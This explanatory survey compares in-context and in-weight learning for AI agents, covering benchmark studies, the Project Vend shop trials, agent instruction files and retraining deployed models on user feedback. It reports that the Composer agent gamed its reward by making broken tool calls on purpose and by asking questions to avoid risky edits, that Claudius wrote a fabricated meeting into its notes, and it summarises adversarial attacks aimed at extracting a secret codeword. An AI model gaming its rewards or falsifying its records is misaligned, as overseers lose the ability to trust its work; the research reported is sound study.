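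In a model with 3 billion weights, on texts of 128,000 tokens, the method predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at retrieving exact details, finding a code hidden in a text of that length 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the standard transformer. This kind of compression may preserve a habit but lose details such as a shop's exact refund rule.

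Sutton complained to Patel that a language model doesn't adjust when a user says something unexpected. The model in this experiment does adjust, by changing its weights, but the change lasts only for the current text, as a hidden state would. The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough. Its loss measures how predictable the text was, regardless of whether the actions in it were right. A long conversation in which the agent pays for the lamp and the customer thanks the agent would therefore train the model to predict more of the same.

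## Direct comparisons of learning in context and learning in weights

ReasoningBank's notes and SDPO's weight updates both brought gains, but those gains can't be compared directly because the models, tasks and baselines differed. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested both learning in context and learning in weights under the same conditions, and their results conflict.

### The same tasks by both routes

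In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues gave 109 tasks in four environments to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, do 21 file-handling jobs with simulated apps, take 22 measurements in ScienceWorld's virtual laboratory and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share details that an agent can learn once and reuse, such as where the library keeps certain code. The researchers ran each environment's tasks in five random orders, starting afresh each time.

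On each new task, the agent made 16 attempts in parallel, and only these counted towards its score. Afterwards it could learn from them and from at least one more batch of attempts at the same task. Each score therefore reflects only what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

In the context-only versions, software added earlier attempts to the agent's context, including the environment's responses and the final result, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when the space ran out. In the weight-only versions, GRPO or SDPO trained the model after each batch, updating only a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

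| How the agent learned | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only (best version) | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| The same context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| The same context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

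Learning in context alone clearly worked better than learning in weights alone. Even the worst of the four context-only versions averaged 43.5 per cent, well above GRPO alone. SDPO alone did slightly worse than no learning because it lost 13 points on the app tasks.

The benefit of adding GRPO is less certain than the top score suggests, because the gain is only 2.2 points and more than half of it comes from one of the five task orders. But GRPO raised the mean with all four context versions, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It also helped in two larger environments, which the researchers ran in a single order.

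Much of the gain from context came from using fewer turns. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 and 40 turns, depending on the environment, and an attempt that hit the limit failed. With past attempts in its context, the agent almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation, and far fewer attempts ran out of turns. The database was the only environment where GRPO alone did about as well as context alone.

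### Skipped checks

Agents with replayed experience also skipped steps they still needed. On the database, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running any query to test it.

In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. In one attempt printed in the paper, an agent learning only from context asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. An agent that also trained with GRPO divided $119 by four to get $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before finishing. This agent succeeded in all 16 of its attempts at the task, while the context-only agent succeeded in 10 of 16.

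Adding GRPO made such checks more common in all four environments, while lookups that the replayed experience had made unnecessary stayed rare. A plausible reason is that a replayed success shows the agent what worked on another task, whereas GRPO's reward depends on the current task. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the checks caused the extra successes. On the electricity bill, the GRPO agent read something back in only 44 per cent of its attempts, yet every attempt was right.

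The researchers also retested finished agents on the tasks they had practised, removing either the context or the new weights. One xarray agent solved 43.8 per cent of the tasks with both, 32.1 per cent with only the new weights and 23.6 per cent with only the context. In the app environment, the new weights alone did worse than the original model.

GRPO and the context versions had 32 attempts at each task, far more than most jobs would allow. SDPO had 48 attempts but made only three weight updates per task, while GRPO made eight, so the comparison between the two training methods is uneven.

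### Forward and backward transfer

An average over a stream of tasks doesn't show whether an agent gets worse at an old job as it learns a new one. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, measured this separately. Their models trained on several stages in turn and took every stage's test after each one. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on stage *j*'s test after training on stages 1 to *i*, let R(0, j) be the original model's accuracy, and let *K* be the number of stages. Then

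backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the model's final accuracy on each stage with its accuracy just after learning that stage, so forgetting makes it negative. Forward transfer compares the model's accuracy on a stage just before learning it with the original model's accuracy on that stage, so it is positive if the earlier stages helped.

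Suppose the shop's agent learns to handle refunds, then deliveries, then complaints, and gets these percentages right:

| After training on | Refunds | Deliveries | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Refunds | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Deliveries | 60 | 75 | 48 |
| Complaints | 55 | 70 | 80 |

Backward transfer is [(55 − 70) + (70 − 75)] / 2 = −10, and forward transfer is [(50 − 40) + (48 − 40)] / 2 = 9. On average, the agent loses ten points on each earlier job but starts each new one nine points higher because of its experience.

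### Four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods, using Qwen3-8B for nearly all their tests. GEPA, which rewrites the system prompt, and ACE, which maintains a playbook, do not change the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO do. The other two are Cartridges, which compresses a body of text into a small block of stored working data, and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights separately for each input.

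| What changed | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Using tools, then financial questions, then biology | SDFT |
| Particular facts | Wikipedia's changes from November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO |
| A slow trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT on future years |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Chains of tasks in web apps such as Gmail | ACE and fine-tuning both helped, but on different models |

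**New kinds of task.** GEPA's performance on the financial questions quickly rose by almost 40 per cent while it trained on them, then fell nearly all the way back just as quickly when it moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting accuracy on all three tasks.

GEPA scored highest on facts that had changed but got worse on facts that hadn't. GRPO improved on the changed facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this apparent loss of old knowledge disappeared when the researchers filtered out cosmetic Wikipedia edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this revised test, fine-tuning and SDFT learned almost none of the new facts. Even the best methods, GRPO and SDPO, learned little, both scoring about 0.22 on the last set of changes compared with 0.17 for the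 untrained model.

In the test of a slow trend, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, while accuracy fell for GEPA, ACE and GRPO. GRPO does badly here because shares often move for reasons unrelated to the report, so it can reward a bad reading that led to a correct prediction by chance. SDFT's lead is weak evidence, though, because by the end only one future year remained, with 50 reports in its test, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 17.

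The agent was tested on chains of actions in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a Gmail label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With ACE's playbook in context, Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0 per cent, but the training data came from a stronger model's successes, so only the ACE agent learned from its own experience. Because the models and training data differed, these results don't show whether learning in context or in weights works better.

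The SDPO results also need careful interpretation, because the method Harrington and colleagues tested under that name differs from Hübotter and colleagues' original. It trains a model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones, whereas the original uses feedback to judge each token.

### A case where weight updates won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found nearly the opposite of what Mirtaheri's group found five months later. Their agent, also built on Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules in its system prompt, such as never revealing a secret codeword. A second model sent it up to three messages designed to make it break a rule, adjusting each message based on how the last one had worked. The agent went through 100 of these scenarios, each with different rules, and a program checked whether it had complied.

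The untrained model resisted attacks 27.2 per cent of the time. It resisted 24.1 per cent of the time when its context included feedback from earlier attacks, and 75.2 per cent after training with SDPO. After training with two other reinforcement learning methods, it reached 43.9 and 49.0 per cent. These final scores include scenarios that the model had trained on. On scenarios it hadn't reached yet, the model averaged 61.2 per cent with SDPO and 28.3 per cent with feedback in context.

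This test was closer to real deployment in one respect, because the agent couldn't try a scenario sixteen times in parallel. To compensate, the system kept records of past attempts and trained on them repeatedly, for up to 50 weight updates. When it kept each record for only one update, SDPO's final score was 45.3 per cent.

Reusing old records is risky, however. One of the other reinforcement learning methods collapsed at the setting that worked best for SDPO. Fallah and colleagues chose their settings in trial runs before the main experiment, which a shop couldn't do with real customers.

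The context-only agent had little useful material. Its memory held up to 20,000 tokens of attackers' messages, verdicts and feedback, but not its own earlier replies. After a failure, the feedback was a general reminder to put the system prompt first and follow every rule, with no mention of which rule the agent had broken. The next scenario had new rules anyway. The agent needed to become more reliable at obeying whatever rules it had, and a record of old attacks didn't teach it to do that.

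SDPO did best in the *CLaaS* experiment and worst in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison of single routes. The extra information given to the teacher may explain the difference. In *CLaaS*, it included a reminder that applied to every scenario. In the other experiment, it was often a successful attempt at the same task, which could encourage the model to answer before exploring. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but haven't tested it.

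### How far a lesson reaches

An agent may also need to apply a lesson in a form it has never seen. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in context and, separately, through finetuning. For example, they taught it that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether it could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp.

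The model generally did better on such reversals, and on simple logical deductions, when it had the facts in context. The gap was widest for descriptions of invented celebrities. After training on sentences that gave the name first, the model almost never picked the right name from the description alone, but it was nearly always right when it had the same sentences in context.

The researchers then had a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the training data. On most of the tests, fine-tuning on this larger set worked as well as or better than giving the model the facts in context. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples protect earlier facts better than repeated statements do. If the shop wanted to train its rule into the weights, it should first have the model write out cases, including one where a customer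 mentions only the delivery date.

Taste is harder to put into words than facts and dates, which was Patel's point about the saxophone. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested learning in context and learning in weights on writing and visual design. Thirty people each worked through 20 tasks with an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, correcting its drafts until they were satisfied. One version of the agent turned the corrections into notes and step-by-step procedures. A second updated its weights to prefer the final draft to its own first attempt, and a third didn't adapt.

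The researchers scored the agent's first drafts, before anyone had corrected them. Success improved by 4.5 to 12.9 per cent with notes and by 4.5 to 20.9 per cent with weight updates. On extra tasks set aside for testing, the gains were 3.2 to 6.6 per cent with notes and 4.8 to 5.2 per cent with weight updates. Weight updates had no clear lead on these extra tasks, which suggests that the important lessons could be written down. But only five people used each version for each kind of work, so differences between people could hide a real advantage for weight updates.

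### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between these comparisons comes from differences in what the agent could learn from the earlier tasks. Learning in context did well when a past attempt contained something the agent could reuse directly, such as the right command or the location of a piece of code. Weight updates did well when the agent needed to change its behavior across situations that shared few details, as in *CLaaS*.

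Learning in context helps early in a stream of tasks, but the context eventually fills up. In one of Mirtaheri and colleagues' versions, the context was full after about four xarray tasks and nothing more was added, yet the agent's average success was 35.6 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent without learning. On the tasks after that point, agents that also trained with GRPO succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for those with frozen weights, though the difference may have come from updates made before the context was full. GRPO alone caught up with learning in context only in the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments.

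Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they taught a model an invented way of rewriting formulas. Learning in context generally worked better with few examples but hardly improved with more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. Weight updates may therefore have the advantage in longer deployments, but the agents in these studies worked through at most 100 tasks or scenarios, far fewer than six months in a job would involve.

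In most of these studies, programs with access to the right answers graded the models' responses. GRPO improved performance on changed facts, where the reward was reliable, but reduced it on share prices, where the reward was unreliable. A misleading record in context can also do harm, but deleting it is easier than selectively undoing a bad weight update.

In most of these experiments, the researchers updated models with 8 to 35 billion weights, much smaller than the leading ones. Small models often make poor use of their context. When Lampinen and colleagues switched to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, learning in context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including logical deductions. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how well models can learn in context. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation also relies on the model's ability to learn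 from its context, so a larger model could learn better both in context and through self-distillation.

Stronger models don't always learn more from experience. In Asawa and colleagues' tests with raw history, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 6.2 per cent of its possible improvement, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash achieved 16.4 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate linearly from the results of small models.

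A small model may also be learning to do something that frontier models already do. The rules in *CLaaS* came from IH-Challenge, a dataset designed to train frontier models to prioritize system instructions over a user's. A model that learned this before release would have less to gain from weight updates during deployment.

Experiments on small models can still show that weight updates can instil a habit that feedback in context did not, and that replayed successes can make an agent careless. Measuring the size of either effect in a frontier model would require testing both learning in context and learning in weights on the same model, with tasks hard enough that it still has something to learn. Asawa and colleagues built such tasks, but tested only systems with frozen weights.

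## Frozen agents observed at work over weeks and months

Since 2025, companies have put agents with frozen weights in charge of small businesses for months at a time, where mistakes cost real money. These trials resemble the job of Patel's new employee more closely than any benchmark does, but they are harder to interpret because nobody repeated them without the agent's notes for comparison.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

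In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over a workplace chat program. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes, such as its balance and expected cash flow.

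Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

The discounts are the clearest test of whether Claudius learned. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. An employee then asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

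Claudius accepted the criticism and stated a better policy, but its behaviour didn't change for long. Anthropic does not say whether the plan got into the notes. The lesson may have been lost between conversations, or Claudius may have read it and given in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, a note would have had to overcome the same habit in every conversation. In the *CLaaS* experiment, weight updates dealt with that kind of problem much better than feedback in context did.

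Claudius did act on some advice. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it launched a service for them. But it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free.

The notes could also be false. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team that never happened, in which Claudius was supposedly told that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal work, and the false memory did no obvious harm. A similar false note about a customer's order or a supplier's price could have done a lot of harm.

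### The second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much healthier business. Claudius now had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The company had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which it had trained specifically for shopkeeping. It had also changed much of what surrounded the model:

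| Problem in the first phase | What people changed |
|---|---|
| Claudius sold stock for less than it cost | The inventory system now always shows the purchase price |
| It quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times | Instructions tell it to research both before answering |
| It had trouble keeping track of dealings with customers | It has software for recording customers and orders |
| It gave too many discounts and free items | It has better prompts and an AI manager |

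Staff at the two companies had studied the failures and decided what to do about them, so they did most of the learning. The furniture shop's accountant would play the same role by typing the rule about purchase dates into the agent's instructions. Of the changes in the table, only the customer records gave Claudius more room to store its own experience.

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes, and compares such procedures to an institution's memory, which keeps new employees from repeating old mistakes. Judging the AI manager, named Seymour Cash, by a single number would be misleading. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. It refused over a hundred requests for leniency toward customers, but it approved about eight times as many, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became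 profitable despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

Anthropic can't say how much each change contributed, because it kept adjusting the set-up during the same months that the newer models arrived. Customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have reduced the number of bad deals even if Claudius hadn't changed. To measure the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have needed to run two similar shops on the same model and regularly erase the notes in one of them. Even then, replacing the model halfway would complicate the result, since a better model may make better use of the same notes.

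Although the trial had no comparison, the return of the discounts shows that a correction can fail to last in real work. The trial can't show how often this happens, because Anthropic reports memorable incidents and gives no count of the corrections that held. Its staff also spent months trying to trick Claudius, which ordinary customers would do less.

The agents still responded to corrections within a conversation. In the second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague said it had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases, a person noticed the mistake before it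 did any damage.

### A café and a store with staff

Later claims are more favourable. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think people could do much better. This is his impression, and he has a commercial interest in the idea. The company has also switched between models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* lists seven vending machines and six language models.

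Andon Labs' more ambitious trials have gone less well. In 2026 it put an agent called Mona, which Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) says runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling, but responded to this real consequence with a useless remedy, ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see its strangest purchases.

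*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Mona started with 300,000 kronor in mid-March and had 18,486 left by June, a loss of 93.8 per cent. The loss is weak evidence of whether Mona learned from its actions. The café didn't open until mid-April, so some of the money was spent before it had any customers, and a new café can run out of money without repeating a mistake.

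A shop in San Francisco provides better evidence about memory. Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The agent, called Luna and built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and hired the staff. De Boer reports in *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco* that on the second day, Luna forgot to schedule anyone to work.

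In a later, longer lapse, Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Andon Labs had stepped in. It asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and then consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

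The policy had been in Luna's memory, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it. Luna kept receiving news of late arrivals and responded to them, but it continued to give warnings that plainly weren't working. Forgetting the policy may not fully explain this. The question about the employee's fit was a strong hint, so Luna might have recommended dismissal without rereading the policy. Its repeated warnings may also reflect the eagerness to please that Anthropic saw in Claudius.

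### Files that load at the start of every session

Coding agents avoid part of Luna's problem by loading their most important notes automatically. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md in the project's folder. Many other agents read AGENTS.md, an open format that Claude Code has also supported since September 2026. OpenAI's Codex looks for such instructions at several levels, including the project's repository, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). The model then has the text in its context, whereas it would have to search for notes saved through Anthropic's memory tool. Automatic loading makes a large difference. In one evaluation that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites, agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nothing reminded them to.

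People, agents and other software can all edit these files. Claude Code and Codex have a command that makes the agent write a first version, which developers can then change. Some programming tools also insert text. The web framework Next.js, for example, adds a warning that its current functions may differ from those in the model's training data. The file thus corrects for outdated knowledge in the frozen weights.

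In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories. It found at least one of the two instruction files in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular. A typical project's instructions ran to 818 words. The most common specific rules were for agents to check their work before declaring it finished, and to write tests.

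Developers or agents had edited 81.8 per cent of the instruction sets since creating them, and about a quarter of all changes to the files were signed by a coding agent. Some of these edits probably record lessons from mistakes, but others keep the instructions up to date with the code. Only 10.8 per cent of the projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules, and 74 per cent of the individual instructions came with no reason. These percentages are approximate because AI models did the classifying. An agent can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, but may not be able to tell when the rule no longer applies.

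### Whether the files improve the work

Repository files are easier to study than shops because a researcher can give an agent the same task with and without the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and coding agent this way, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex. The tests used 300 tasks from repositories without such files and 138 from repositories whose developers had provided one. The table compares the agents' results with a file to their results without one.

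| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular repositories | An AI model | −0.5% | +20% |
| 138 from lesser-known repositories | An AI model | −2% | +23% |
| The same 138 | The developers | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is large enough to rule out chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner, because a capable agent can find its own way around a repository.

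However, the study may not measure the files' main benefit. For the 138 tasks, the researchers wanted tests that any working solution would pass. A solution could therefore pass while breaking every local convention, which a model can't learn before release. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual requirements. The tasks were also all in Python, which models already know well.

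Later results are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude and Codex on real repositories and found that context files had no detectable effect on how often their code passed the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reviews other evaluations, including one that found rules files improved success and another that found they reduced running time. A third study turned the rules into automatic checks outside the model, which raised compliance to 88.3 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. Such checks improve the results without teaching the agent anything.

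An agent that follows its notes closely will also follow them when they are wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to add features to projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, much newer models than those in Gloaguen's study. They followed the outdated file in about 90 per cent of their choices, even though the existing code showed how the project now did things. To remedy this, Xu and Wu propose adding one sentence to the instructions.

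## Deployed models that are retrained on their own use

Some companies update a model's weights based on how people react to its outputs after release. They record these reactions, train on them and put the new weights into the same product, sometimes within hours. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, but over several versions the product can complete all five steps of learning from consequences.

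### Chatbots that learned from their users

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a self-feeding chatbot built for small talk. After each reply, the bot estimated from the person's response whether they were satisfied. If so, it saved their response as an example of good conversation. If not, it apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The researchers periodically retrained the bot on the saved responses and the answers to this question.

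The bot's test was to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 examples of conversations between people, it was right 30.3 per cent of the time. Adding 60,000 saved responses and 60,000 answers to its question raised this to 39.7 per cent. When the bot started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised its accuracy only from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent. Adding 20,000 answers helped about as much as adding 60,000 saved responses.

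The bot's accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent when the researchers trained it on its own replies that seemed to have satisfied people. The people in the experiment were paid to chat, so they may have answered the bot's question more patiently than ordinary users would.

Meta tested this idea publicly in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that adults in the United States could use on a website. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot in its title as an agent that "continually learns", but a footnote explains that training would happen in large batches and not during use. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it.

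Users' feedback on the chatbot's replies was unreliable. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, asked paid workers to check some of the replies. The workers rated 89.7 per cent of the liked replies as good, but also 82.5 per cent of those that had received no reaction, so a thumbs-up was weak evidence that a reply was good. They also approved of 53.2 per cent of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. About 30 per cent of users had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot.

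Xu and colleagues therefore used the workers' ratings as well as the users' feedback to train a reward model, a network that scores replies. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3, an improvement due partly to the paid workers' ratings.

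### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model gets simpler feedback. It suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept a suggestion or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these choices.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose Cursor wants it to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The company can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

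0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose an accepted suggestion adds 0.75 to the model's reward and a rejected one subtracts 0.25. The average reward from showing a suggestion is then above zero only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10 per cent chance is worth −0.15, so the model should show nothing. More generally, if acceptance adds *a* and rejection subtracts *b*, the model should show a suggestion when *p* is greater than b/(a + b). Swapping the two numbers, so that acceptance adds 0.25 and rejection subtracts 0.75, would raise the threshold to 75 per cent.

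The model never has to output *p*, because training makes suggestions more likely in situations where they tend to earn a positive reward. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot handled the same problem differently in 2022. A separate program scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15 per cent. The filter spared programmers some bad suggestions, but the model kept producing them, whereas Cursor's method changes the model.

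Cursor's Tab model gets only one attempt at each situation, so its training can't compare several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. Instead, training compares the reward for each suggestion with the fixed reward of zero for making no suggestion, and averages over a very large number of requests. The policy gradient needs data generated by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

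The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

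Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. The model is still rewarded if a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion and discovers the bug a week later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code. It uses these measures to choose between finished models in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Users' behaviour affects which model GitHub releases, but does not directly adjust any weights.

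### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. Practice environments can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but they can't reproduce the programmer nearly as well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore train the agent on its work with real users:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
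2. Software turns what those people did into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The company tests the new version, including on CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes into use.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often with this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The agent also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which may have prevented some complaints. Still, both measures come from what people did after the agent acted, and whether an edit lasts is a better test of its quality than whether someone initially accepted it.

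Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began making broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20 per cent, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as examples of bad behaviour.

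The agent also learned to avoid penalties by asking questions. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so when an edit looked risky, it asked the user to clarify the request instead. Cursor couldn't simply penalise all questions, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. When Cursor saw in its monitoring that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits, it changed the reward function to stop the decline.

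Both tricks work for the same reason Tab's reward does. If acting is likely to earn a negative reward and doing nothing earns zero, the model learns to do nothing. Cursor wants this from a program that interrupts people with suggestions, but not from an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is true only of failures that users can see and that affect the reward. In both cases, engineers had to repair the reward, so Javed's question about what would happen if all the engineers went on holiday applies even to training on real-world data.

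### Corrections hidden in ordinary work

A rejected suggestion shows that the programmer didn't want it, but not what they wanted instead. The self-feeding chatbot has to ask users for that information, while CodeBuddy, a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent, gets it from the code the programmer eventually writes. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software saves whatever is now between those two pieces. A language model trims this to the length of a useful suggestion, filters remove faulty or unsafe code, and the completion model is trained to produce what is left.

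The main training set contained 50,000 such examples. Over 10,000 people each made an average of 273 requests a day, so the set was equivalent to less than 2 per cent of one day's requests. Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own developers rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

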